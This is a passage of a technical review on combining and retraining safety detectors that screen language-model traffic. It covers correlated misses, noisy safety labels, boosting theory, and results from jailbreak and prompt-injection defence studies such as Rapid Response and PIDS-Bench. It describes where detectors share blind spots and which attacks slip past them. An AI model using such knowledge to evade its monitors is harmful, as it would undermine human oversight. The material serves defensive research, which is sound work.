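The better pair also used less computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while an external detector with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Pairing the small detector with the probe adds almost no computation, whereas pairing it with the extra-small detector adds about a third. All three detectors learned from the same training distribution, so extra training examples can't explain the gain either.

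Cunningham and colleagues attribute the result to the detectors picking up different things. On the red-team exchanges, the probe's and the small detector's scores had a lower rank correlation than those of the two external detectors. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the correlation covers all 7,000 exchanges and the detectors caught most of them. Two detectors could rank the easy cases differently and still miss the same hard ones. Attacks succeeded less often against the pair, which is more direct evidence that some of their misses differed.

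The researchers chose the mixing weight for each pair on the test set itself, which favours the pairs. The effect is probably small for the best pair, because equal weights did almost as well. The deployed system uses nearly equal weights, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the external detector. The harmless traffic used for calibration is a larger concern, because the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external detectors did. Two systems with equal refusal rates on general conversation may therefore differ in how often they refuse chemists and biologists. The test also replayed recorded attacks, so it didn't include attackers adapting to the new pairs.

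The earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found a smaller gain from a cascade in which a weak detector screened prompts for the strongest one. For some thresholds, the cascade did slightly better than running the strongest detector on every prompt. The researchers think the weak detector removed many harmless prompts that the strong one would have flagged, but few harmful prompts that the strong one would have caught. Low correlation between the two detectors' false alarms therefore helps an AND pair.

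### When a lower threshold does as well

Adding a second detector can appear to help a lot only because the first detector's threshold is too high. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a small cybersecurity model that can judge requests in two ways. A fast mode returns a score in about 8 milliseconds, and a slow mode writes out a verdict. The combined system used the slow mode for requests that scored between 0.3 and 0.7 in the fast mode. Both modes belong to the same model, and neither was trained on the other's errors.

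The test used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks and of harmless prompts that resemble them.

| System | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast mode, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Fast mode, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% |
| Fast mode, with slow mode for the middle band | 94.4% | 14.8% |
| Slow mode alone | 96.6% | 14.3% |

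Compared with the fast mode at a threshold of 0.3, the combined system catches 5.5 percentage points more of the harmful requests, but it also flags more than twice as many harmless ones. An equal comparison is with a fast mode that uses the 0.2 threshold on a random 85% of requests and the 0.3 threshold on the rest. It would flag 14.8% of harmless requests and catch about 94.5% of harmful ones, which matches the combined system without using the slow mode.

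The settings help explain the result. Outside the middle band, the combined system flagged every request that scored above 0.2, so it flagged those between 0.2 and 0.3 without running the slow mode. The slow mode could therefore only withdraw flags that a plain threshold of 0.2 would have raised. It withdrew about 3 of 34 false alarms and about 22 correct flags.

The test had only 210 harmless requests, so one false alarm changes the rate by about half a percentage point, and the highest and lowest rates in the last three rows differ by just four requests. That difference is too small to show which of these systems has the lowest false-alarm rate. The catch rates are more reliable, and the slow mode alone caught about 44 more harmful requests than the combination. The combination's advantage is that it ran the slow mode on only about a third of requests.

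The two experiments also used different combination rules. In Anthropic's pairs, both scores counted towards every verdict. In Mayoral-Vilches's system, the slow verdict replaced the fast score within the band, which discarded any information that only the fast mode had.

### How much detectors' misses overlap

The most direct measurement of overlap comes from detectors that check the actions of AI agents. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) extended the AgentTrust tests with more language models and a third benchmark, for a total of 560 harmful actions. The study combined existing detectors, none of which was fitted to another's misses.

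| Pair | Misses of each alone | Pair's misses if independent | Pair's actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Hand-written rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The figures for the two language models imply a correlation of about 0.43 between their misses. Across all six pairs of language models, the correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.60 when Yang counted a referral to a human reviewer as a miss. For the four pairs that joined the rules with a language model, it was between −0.03 and 0.05. This doesn't prove that the rules err independently, because the pair in the table shared only seven misses and a formal test for independence was inconclusive. Yang also didn't hold the total false-alarm rate fixed, so the table shows how far the misses overlap but not which pair would perform better at the same false-alarm rate.

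Adding the rules to three language models caught 17 to 28 actions that all three had missed, depending on which three were used. Adding a fourth language model caught 0 to 13. Mixing models from different companies had no clear advantage.

Yang then added a set of rules for cloud systems, which lowered the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The combined system of rules and three language models still missed the same actions as before, because the language models had already caught every additional action the new rules caught. Similarly, if a developer trains a second detector on harmful content in general, the detector's own miss rate can fall a great deal because it gets better at catching content that the first detector already catches.

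A detector also has to catch enough harmful actions itself, even if its errors differ from the other detector's. The original rules missed 53% of harmful actions on the new benchmark, which mostly covered systems they weren't written for. A detector that misses half of all harmful actions will let through about half of those the other misses, even if their errors are independent.

Some of the overlap arises because certain harmful requests are hard for almost any detector to recognise. Yang estimates that this explains 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the measure of difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed met the same problem when they tested their seven safeguards with attacks adapted to each one. Correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the strongest, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But two runs of the same attack on a chatbot with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, because the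 chatbot answers some harmful requests more readily than others. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation on one chatbot and 34% on another.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards as complete systems. No pair let through fewer attacks than its stronger member did alone. Most of these safeguards had blocked almost nothing under attack, so combining them could add little. Six safeguards together did better. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time against all six, compared with 65% against the best one alone, but the rate calculated from separate tests of each safeguard was 47%. A developer who expects attackers to adapt should therefore test the assembled pair, since the joint miss rate on recorded attacks may be too low.

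The model's own safety training acts as a kind of first detector, so a text detector adds most when it catches requests the model would answer. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested four text detectors on 647 requests, each worded at three levels of bluntness, with every threshold set to give 1% false alarms on WildChat. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the bluntest versions but only 15% of the softest, which the model also answered most often. All four detectors caught a smaller share of the requests the model answered than of those it refused, and the harmful requests that got through were largely ones that every detector missed. This pattern held at thresholds giving 0.1% to 10% false alarms, so neither a looser threshold nor another detector of the same type would have eliminated the difference.

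Studies that report only how often detectors agree are harder to interpret. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests chatbots that answer from retrieved documents, Llama Guard and WildGuard had an agreement score of 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The other two pairs of detectors scored 0.47 and 0.48. Lower agreement could mean that the detectors miss different cases, but it could also mean that they raise different false alarms or define harm differently. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing the detectors' outputs with correct labels.

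### Blind spots from shared training data

Detectors can miss the same content because they learned from the same examples. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two widely used training sets and found that a surface feature of answers appeared almost only with the "harmless" label. This gave detectors trained on those sets a shared blind spot, which was much smaller in detectors trained on differently built data.

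A single gap of this kind can account for most of the correlation between two detectors. Suppose 5% of harmful content is of a kind missing from the shared data, and both detectors miss all of it. Each also misses about 5.3% of the remaining 95%, independently of the other. Each detector then misses 10% of harmful content overall, and 5.3% gets past both. The correlation between their errors is 0.47, close to what Yang measured for two language models, although the errors are unrelated outside the gap. A third detector trained on the same data would lower the joint miss rate only to 5.0%, and adding more such detectors could not lower it below 5%.

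Language models may make the same errors even when different developers build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and more so for accurate models and for those with the same developer or base architecture. It mainly measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. That measure is uninformative for detectors that only answer "safe" or "unsafe", because two wrong answers always match, so the result is indirect evidence about safety detectors. It still suggests that replacing both detectors in a pair with stronger models could increase the overlap between their errors while reducing the number of errors each one makes.

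In Anthropic's experiment, a probe trained on the same kind of examples as the external detectors still improved the result. The probe read the guarded model's activations instead of the text, which gave it different evidence about the same exchange. But if the training data labels a kind of harmful content as safe, a probe will learn that label as readily as a text detector will. A different input can help the second detector recognise harm that the labels cover, while filling a gap in the labels requires new examples.

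## Mislabelled and borderline cases among the errors

The methods described so far treat every disagreement between the first detector and a label as the detector's error. Sometimes the detector is right and the label is wrong, so a developer who collects the disagreements also collects mislabelled cases. Suppose 1% of 100,000 labelled cases have the wrong label, and the detector gives the correct verdict 97% of the time, whether or not the label is right. It disagrees with 3,940 labels, and 970 of those labels are wrong.

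| | Detector right 97% of the time | Detector right 99.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts on correctly labelled cases | 2,970 | 495 |
| Correct verdicts on mislabelled cases | 970 | 995 |
| All disagreements with the labels | 3,940 | 1,490 |
| Share that are label mistakes | 25% | 67% |

The more accurate the first detector is, the less reliable the list of its errors becomes. With η for the share of wrong labels and a for the detector's accuracy:

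share of label mistakes = ηa ÷ (ηa + (1 − η)(1 − a))

This assumes that label mistakes and detector errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a person and a detector can both get a confusing case wrong. If the 97% detector were wrong on 30% of the mislabelled cases, its answers would differ from 3,400 labels, and 700 of those labels (21%) would be mistakes. The other 300 mislabelled cases would not appear among the errors, because the detector's answer would match the wrong label.

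Apparent misses are especially unreliable when harm is rare. In the example of a million exchanges, suppose labellers wrongly mark 0.1% of the 999,000 harmless ones as harmful. The first detector passes about 989 of these, and each looks like a miss. Only 100 misses are real, so about nine in ten apparent misses are label mistakes, and a second detector trained on them would mostly learn to flag ordinary traffic. Labelling harmful exchanges as harmless distorts the false alarms much less. If labellers did this to 5% of the harmful exchanges, the detector would flag 45 of those 50, out of roughly 10,000 apparent false alarms.

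### Wrong labels, unclear policies and real failures

In some disagreements between the detector and the label, neither is wrong, because the policy doesn't settle whether the content is harmful. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied why annotators disagree by training a simple, readable model to imitate each one. They used the DICES dataset, in which 123 people each rated 350 chatbot conversations. The task was to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some annotators wrongly marked safe replies as unsafe because the user's message was harmful. Others marked a reply as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy did not say whether that was acceptable.

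The right response to a doubtful label depends on its cause. Oesterling and colleagues recommend better instructions where annotators misunderstood the task, a clearer policy where the wording is ambiguous, and deliberation where people hold different values. A second detector can help only where the policy is clear, the label is right and the first detector failed. If its training data includes unclear cases, it will learn whichever answer happens to be more common in the labels, although nobody will have chosen it as the policy.

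The treatment of borderline cases can greatly change a detector's measured performance. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a detector that labels content as safe, unsafe or controversial, and lets its operator decide how to treat the controversial cases. On the ToxicChat benchmark, the largest version has an F1 score of 82.8 if controversial cases count as safe and 68.9 if they count as unsafe. On the Aegis benchmark, the scores are 76.0 and 91.4. The detector's outputs are the same in both settings, so many of its apparent errors come from how each benchmark labels borderline content.

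Disagreement over safety labels is often far above the 1% in the worked example, though not every disagreement means the original label was wrong. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label part of BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, and every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the examples. *Protect* (2025), a paper on a company's safety detectors, reports that a stronger model changed about 21% of the original labels in its training data. Most of the changed labels had marked harmless items as violations, a mistake that creates false misses.

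Annotators disagree more on difficult cases. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, asked people to relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset Oldfield and colleagues used for their probes. They chose prompts to which a set of detectors gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. The new labels matched the originals for only 72% of the prompts, and most of the mismatches were on adversarial ones. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, with a chance-corrected score of 0.55. The first detector's errors are also a selection of difficult cases, so these figures are probably a better guide to them than figures from a random sample.

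A high overall agreement rate can hide disagreement about the replies that one judge flags. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard and a judge based on a DeepSeek model agreed on 90% of 400 chatbot replies. But Llama Guard flagged only 62 of the replies, and the other judge labelled 26 of those safe. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people reviewed 240 replies, deliberately chosen to include many on which automatic judges disagreed. Even after resolving their differences, the reviewers considered only 132 clearly safe or clearly harmful.

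### What boosting does with wrong labels

AdaBoost's first update gives the errors half of the total weight. In the example of 100,000 cases, the mislabelled 1% would then carry about 12% of the weight with the 97% detector and 33% with the 99.5% detector. Schapire's 1990 scheme has the same effect. Hard-example mining can be worse because it favours the most confident errors. These are the most likely to be label mistakes, since an accurate detector is rarely both confident and wrong.

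Gradient boosting also treats a wrong label like a real miss. A harmless exchange that is labelled harmful and scores 0.02 affects training as much as a harmful exchange with the same score. Just Train Twice repeats every error a fixed number of times when it trains the second model, so a wrong label gains weight only once.

Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, measured how wrong labels affect AdaBoost. He compared a single decision tree with an AdaBoost ensemble of up to 100 trees and with bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data and combines their votes. On 33 tasks without added noise, AdaBoost beat the single tree on 17 and lost on none. He then randomly changed a share of the labels in nine datasets. The table gives wins, losses and ties for the first method named in each column.

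| Labels changed | AdaBoost against one tree | Bagging against one tree | AdaBoost against bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 4–0–5 | 5–0–4 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 6–0–3 | 1–5–3 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 5–0–4 | 1–6–2 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 7–0–2 | 0–6–3 |

With 5% of the labels wrong, AdaBoost had already lost its advantage over a single tree. Dietterich found that, on one dataset with 20% of the labels wrong, the mislabelled cases soon had half of the total weight. Bagging may be less affected because each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples, including some of the mislabelled ones. Dietterich warns that his statistical test finds differences more often than it should, but AdaBoost's decline relative to bagging is too large for that to explain.

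The problem arises even with only one extra detector. If 20% of the labels in the worked example were wrong, AdaBoost's first update would put 44% of the weight on them.

### Long and Servedio's theorem

Replacing AdaBoost's exponential loss with a gentler one doesn't always work, as Long and Servedio (2010) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*. Their theorem covers methods that take a weighted vote of a fixed set of models and choose the weights to minimise a convex loss, such as AdaBoost's loss or log loss. The loss depends on the margin, which is positive when the vote is right and grows with its confidence.

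For any such loss and any rate of random label flips between 0 and one half, there is a dataset on which the method finds a weighted vote that classifies every example correctly if the labels are clean. When labels are flipped at that rate, the method instead finds a vote that is wrong on half of the examples. Stopping the training early doesn't help, and a limit on the total vote weight fixed in advance still allows an error arbitrarily close to one half.

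The proof needs only two models and four examples, all of them positive. With γ as a small positive number, the models' scores are:

- (1, 0) for one example, on which the first model is confident
- (γ, 5γ) for another
- (γ, −γ) for the remaining two, which are identical

A vote that uses only the first model classifies all four examples correctly. But when some labels are flipped, copies of the first example appear with a negative label, and relying heavily on the first model increases the loss, because its confident predictions on those copies count as errors. The method can lower its loss by giving the second model more weight, which also improves the score of the second example. It adds so much weight that the last two examples get a negative total, and the vote misclassifies both.

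The theorem shows that such datasets exist, not that boosting fails on most noisy data. It also leaves open whether boosting can tolerate noise below a limit that depends on how well the models separate the clean data. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects later papers that cite the theorem, some of which describe the failure as a flaw in any boosting method with a convex loss. In *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) conclude that the restriction to linear votes causes the failure, not the loss or the algorithm.

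For a pair of detectors, the theorem applies most directly when the developer only fits weights to existing scores. It doesn't apply in the same way to a language model trained to correct the first detector's score, because that model isn't restricted to a linear vote. But a model that flexible may memorise the wrong labels instead.

### Giving up on cases that stay wrong

BrownBoost, which Yoav Freund introduced in 2001, uses a loss that is not convex. It raises the weight of a wrongly judged case at first, but lowers it again if the case remains far on the wrong side. The developer sets an error goal, which is roughly the share of cases that the method may give up on. Training runs on a clock t from 0 to 1, and a case with margin s gets a weight proportional to:

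exp(−(s + z(1 − t))² ÷ (2(1 − t)))

Here z depends on the error goal and is about 1.64 for a goal of 5%. The weights form a bell curve that narrows and moves towards a margin of zero as time runs out. Three-quarters of the way through, a case with a margin of −2 has less than 1% of the weight of a case at −0.5, whereas AdaBoost would give the case at −2 4.5 times the weight of the other.

*Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund, 2014) tested BrownBoost on data built to Long and Servedio's design. With 20% of the labels flipped, BrownBoost's error on the true labels was 3%, compared with 23% for both AdaBoost and LogitBoost, which uses log loss. On a version with a wider separation between the classes, the errors were 2% for BrownBoost, 6% for AdaBoost and 4% for LogitBoost. The second dataset may be a better guide to ordinary data, because the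 first follows a design meant to defeat convex boosting.

The result depends on the error goal. With 20% noise, a goal of 22% gave no errors on the true training labels, while a goal of 18% gave 34% errors. Cheamanunkul and colleagues therefore start the goal at zero and raise it slightly whenever training gets stuck.

A single error goal is dangerous for a safety detector because BrownBoost could meet it while giving up on every known miss. A goal of 1% on 100,000 cases lets it give up on about 1,000 of them, and if the data contains 100 known misses, all 100 could be among those. The developer would need to weight the misses more heavily or set a separate goal for harmful cases.

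### Relabelling, capped weights and soft labels

In blind relabelling, a second person labels the cases where the detector and the original label disagree, without seeing either the label or the detector's output. At one minute each, the 3,940 disagreements in the worked example would take about 66 hours. If the new labels were wrong 5% of the time, keeping only the confirmed errors would cut the share of label mistakes from 25% to 1.7%. If they were wrong 28% of the time, the share would still be 11%, and the developer would discard 832 real errors. The developer should also mix in cases where the detector and label agreed, so that reviewers can't assume every case is disputed.

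Adjudication takes less human work if people review only the examples on which models disagree. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) accepted a label when three models agreed on both the verdict and the kind of harm, which settled 20,133 examples, and sent the disputed ones to human annotators. As with other votes between models, the annotators never see a harmful example that all the models label safe.

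A cap on weights limits how much any one case can influence training. In the worked example, if an error counts at most five times as much as a correctly judged case, the label mistakes carry about 4% of the total weight instead of 12%. But the share on real errors also falls, from 38% to 13%, because the cap applies to both. MadaBoost, a version of AdaBoost, has a similar cap, as a case's weight stops growing once the case is misclassified. In Long and Servedio's experiment with 10% wrong labels, MadaBoost's average training error was 27%, compared with 33% for AdaBoost and 30% for LogitBoost, so the cap helped only a little.

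Soft labels record how divided the annotators were. If six of ten annotators call an exchange harmful, its label is 0.6, and a detector score of 0.02 produces a pull of 0.58 instead of the 0.98 produced by a label of 1. *PluriHarms* (2026) supports keeping such disagreement as information about people's values instead of averaging it away. The main cost is paying several people to label each case. Soft labels also can't correct a misunderstanding that most annotators share.

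A third category, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial", is a coarser alternative that doesn't need many annotators. The Qwen team split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, one to flag more and the other to flag less. Each pair then labelled the half it wasn't trained on, and the team marked an example as controversial when the pair's labels conflicted. *DT-Guard* (2026) also keeps a borderline category, and uses repeated voting and expert checks to settle its labels. With either approach, a developer can leave the unclear examples out of the second detector's training without losing track of them.

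### The risk of removing rare harms

Some developers might prefer to remove any case that models keep getting wrong, for example by training several models on different parts of the data and dropping the held-out cases that all of them misjudge. This removes many wrong labels, but the filter cannot distinguish those from a new kind of harm. If only 3 of the 100 known misses are of a certain kind, the models have too few examples to learn it, so they will probably get all three wrong, and the filter will remove cases that the developer built the second detector to catch.

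Removing cases on which people disagree causes a similar problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages. Their reliability scores were between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that each psychiatrist applied a consistent but different view of good care. Dropping the disputed replies would therefore remove many of the most serious cases, and averaging the ratings might produce labels that match none of the three views.

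A safer rule is to remove no case labelled harmful until a person has read it. In the example of a million exchanges, this means reading 1,089 apparent misses, which would take about 18 hours. The developer can filter the roughly 10,000 apparent false alarms automatically, because they contain few label mistakes and losing some of them does little harm.

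## Why the second detector can learn only the known misses

Even if every label is correct, a second detector can train only on the misses that someone has found. It will catch other misses only if they share a feature with the known ones that harmless exchanges lack. Suppose the 100 misses in the million-exchange example fall into twelve kinds, and the developer has examples of four. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the other eight kinds from harmless exchanges.

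*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers at the security company Sangfor, which employs some of the researchers, closed six gaps in a detector one after another. Three were jailbreak techniques and three were kinds of harm that the training data had not covered. In each round, language models wrote about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples of the new threat. The developers then retrained the same detector on a selection of these and on examples kept from earlier rounds. The table gives its F1 score on each threat.

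| Threat, in order of training | Original detector | Just before the threat's own round | After that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jailbreak technique | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Second jailbreak technique | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
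| Third jailbreak technique | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Five training rounds aimed at other threats raised the score on the third jailbreak technique by 11 points, and the round aimed at that technique raised it by 28. The original scores are low partly because the researchers chose threats that the detector had missed, but that choice doesn't explain why most of the scores stayed low until the developers trained on the corresponding threat.

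### Few examples from few sources

A developer can estimate what share of misses are of kinds not yet in the collection, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. The share is roughly the number of kinds found exactly once divided by the total number of misses found. If a random audit finds 50 misses of 12 kinds, and 6 of those kinds appear only once, then about 12% of all misses (6 ÷ 50) are of kinds the developer has never seen.

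The method assumes a random sample of misses, which reports and red-teaming do not provide. Searching for exchanges that resemble a known miss distorts the estimate even more. Once the developer finds a second example of each of the 6 rare kinds this way, no kind has appeared exactly once, so the estimate falls to zero. The collection then looks complete, although the developer has learned nothing about the unseen kinds.

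### Features that identify the source

The second detector may also learn the writing style of the people who wrote the known misses instead of what makes the misses harmful. Suppose a developer has 100 known misses, and 80 of them come from red-teamers who write long, formal prompts. About 1% of harmless traffic is also long and formal. A detector that flags only this style catches 80% of the known misses at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and it does equally well on a test set drawn at random from the same collection. But if only 5% of the misses in real traffic have this style, then in traffic with 100 misses and about 989,000 harmless prompts, the detector catches 5 misses and adds about 9,890 false alarms.

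*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much a random train-test split can overstate a detector's performance. Fomin trained probes to separate malicious from harmless prompts, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Each probe was a single detector trained on pooled data, not on another detector's errors. With a random split, the main probe had an AUC of 0.996, meaning that a random malicious prompt scored higher than a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing, the AUC fell to 0.912. Probes on four language models lost between 8.0 and 16.5 points of AUC in this way.

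Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset was enough to label their prompts correctly. A separate model could identify a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. But the gap averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, so single-label datasets can't fully explain it.

Fomin does not claim that source-specific features cause the gap. Removing 14 of them from one detector lowered its AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Removing the 16 activation directions that best identified the dataset slightly lowered overall accuracy on unseen datasets. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another, so some of the information that identifies a source also helps to identify an attack.

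Seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, changed average accuracy on unseen datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. None involved training on the detector's errors, but the results suggest that a developer can't make up for missing sources by reweighting the ones already in the collection.

### Hard negatives in PIDS-Bench

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports a similar limit when the researchers tried to correct false alarms. They trained two small language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, to detect prompt injections, and the models had F1 scores of 98.8 and 98.3 on test data like the training data. The researchers then ran both models on 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security or give instructions in language similar to an attack. They had written or curated 600 of these prompts themselves and chosen the other 872 from three public collections by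 topic, without looking at what any detector flagged.

To reduce the false alarms, the researchers added 419 hard negatives (curated harmless prompts with security-related wording) to the 27,093 training examples. None of the 419 appeared in the test. The researchers then retrained each detector separately and did not train a second detector on the first one's errors. The table gives false-alarm rates averaged over five training runs, with the threshold at 0.5.

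| Harmless prompts | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated (600) | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| From public collections (872) | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| All (1,472) | 38.3% | 18.4% | 47.0% | 23.6% |

In an average run of DeBERTa, the hard negatives removed 288 of the 289 false alarms on curated prompts but only 4 of the 274 on public ones. The halving of false alarms in the last row therefore comes almost entirely from the curated prompts. DistilBERT improved by 7 points on the public prompts, but the change varied so much between runs that it could be chance (p = 0.13). Retraining left the F1 scores on ordinary test data unchanged and lowered them by 1.3 and 2.7 points on text about medicine, law, finance and code.

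Using more hard negatives did not help. Shire and Kim repeated the experiment with 100, 200, 300 and 419 of them, and the false-alarm rate on public prompts showed no consistent trend for either detector.

Moving the threshold didn't solve the problem either, because the detectors made many of their errors with high confidence. In one training run, before it was trained on the hard negatives, DeBERTa gave 32.1% of the harmless stress prompts a score of 0.9 or more and 62.8% a score of 0.1 or less. No threshold gave any of the trained detectors both an F1 score of at least 95 and a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on the public prompts. With F1 at that level, DeBERTa's lowest false-alarm rate averaged 22.6%.

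Wording explains part of the pattern. Shire and Kim also trained a simple detector on word frequencies, which gave high weights to words such as "system", "internal" and "disregard". Terms for overriding instructions appeared in 22.7% of the harmless public prompts. A list of hand-written patterns caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test data but flagged 23% of the harmless stress prompts. Sentence structure also mattered. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that contained an explicit instruction, such as adopting a persona, and 25% of the rest.

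The source of a prompt had a smaller, separate effect. DeBERTa's false-alarm rate was 37% on the collection that contributed nothing to its training data, but 18% and 5% on the two that contributed paraphrased examples. The first collection also had more of the instruction-like structure, but a difference between sources remained after the researchers controlled for structure.

Shire and Kim did not test hard negatives that match the public prompts, but they say these might close the gap. Their result is therefore evidence against substituting curated prompts for real ones, not against hard negatives in general. The obvious next experiment would be for a developer with a deployed detector to collect false alarms from its own traffic.

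### Rapid Response and jailbreak proliferation

The best-known experiment on learning from a few misses had more encouraging results. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) used Llama Guard 2, a detector with 8 billion parameters, to screen the prompts sent to three chatbots, and tested six jailbreak techniques. For each technique, the developer saw between 1 and 25 successful attacks, all of them known misses because they had got past the detector.

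The defence depended on jailbreak proliferation, in which a larger language model summarised how an observed attack worked and then wrote new attacks of the same type for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per technique. The researchers compared five ways of using the results. The strongest was to fine-tune Llama Guard on the observed attacks, the generated ones and an equal number of harmless prompts, and then reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

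With one observed example per technique, the fine-tuned detector reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same types by 99.6%. It reduced the success rate of variants that the developer had not seen by 93.6%. The fraction of the original success rate that remained was about 16 times as large for these variants.

Two of the other methods built a separate filter from the same examples, which is close to fitting a second detector to the first one's misses. One filter was a list of regular expressions (text patterns) that a language model wrote and checked against harmless prompts. The other was a logistic regression on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text. With one example per technique, the regular expressions also reduced the success of the same attacks more than 15-fold. Both filters did noticeably worse than the fine-tuned detector on the unseen variants.

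This doesn't show that retraining is better than adding a second detector. The embedding filter was a linear model on top of a small network, while the fine-tuned detector was a large language model that already encoded a great deal of information about harmful requests. A second detector of the same size might have carried over just as well. The paper doesn't specify whether Llama Guard kept running beside the two filters. If it did, each filter formed an OR pair with it. If it didn't, neither filter had the benefit of Llama Guard's catches.

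The fine-tuned detector missed far fewer attacks when it was trained with generated examples. With one observed example and no generated ones, it let through about 12% of attacks, averaged over the familiar types and their variants. With 1,000 attempts per technique, it let through about 1.3%. In the run without generated attacks, the researchers repeated the observed ones until the training set was equally large, so the improvement came from more varied examples, not longer training.

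More hard negatives gave no such improvement in PIDS-Bench, probably because its test examples were less similar to the training examples. The generated attacks covered many harmful requests, and the test used the same techniques or close variants. In PIDS-Bench, the added examples were more curated prompts, but the remaining false alarms were on prompts from other sources. Extra examples therefore seem to help the detector handle a known kind of error better, but not other kinds.

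The unseen variants in this experiment all belonged to the six known techniques, and each was a modified version of an attack that the detector had trained on. The 15-fold reduction is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would catch a seventh technique. The low refusal rate may also not hold for other prompts, because the harmless training prompts came from WildChat, the same collection the researchers used to measure refusals. They acknowledge that the detector may have partly adapted to it.

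Jailbreak proliferation also depends on the model that writes the examples. Replacing the weakest generator with the strongest reduced successful attacks against the fine-tuned detector by about 40%, although the improvement was not steady from one generator to the next. Peng and colleagues found that many of the generated attacks did not follow the technique they were meant to imitate. Sangfor uses a similar method. Of 15 threats, the only one it twice failed to close was an attack in languages that the generating models handled poorly.

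Where the method works, what a detector learns about a known technique can carry over to examples from another source. Ming and colleagues reproduced the three jailbreak techniques from published research and tested their final detector on these versions, which were not in their training data. Its F1 scores were 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4, compared with 74.8, 82.2 and 71.5 for the original detector.

### Training on errors alone

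A model trained only on another detector's errors may fail on cases that the other detector handles easily. Ming and colleagues measured this by varying which of the 4,000 new examples they kept. They ran the current detector eight times on each example and counted the example as hard if any verdict was wrong or if the detector's average confidence was 80% or less. They then trained on the hard examples alone, on the hard examples plus some easy ones, or on all the examples. These choices changed the examples of one new threat but not the training method.

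| Training examples for the new threat | Gambling: misses | Gambling: false alarms | Second jailbreak technique: misses | Second jailbreak technique: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original detector) | 57.4% | 17.8% | 2.6% | 66.9% |
| Hard examples only | 10.1% | 8.8% | 10.6% | 3.1% |
| Hard and some easy examples | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| All 4,000 | 3.1% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.4% |

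The original detector flagged nearly everything written with the second jailbreak technique, whether harmful or not, so most of the hard examples were harmless. Training on the hard examples alone removed most of the false alarms but made the detector miss four times as many harmful prompts. Adding 561 easy examples to the 1,674 hard ones brought the miss rate back down to 2.3%.

The paper reports that leaving out the easy examples lowered F1 by 8 to 9 points on both threats. The figure for gambling matches the error rates in the table. For the jailbreak technique, the printed F1 score of 89.37 is identical to the catch rate, but the error rates imply a score of about 94, so the real drop was probably nearer 5 points.

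The balance of easy examples mattered as well as their number. For gambling, the original detector was better at recognising harmless text, and the best result came from keeping more of the easy harmless examples. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.5% to 8.0%, even though the training set was slightly larger.

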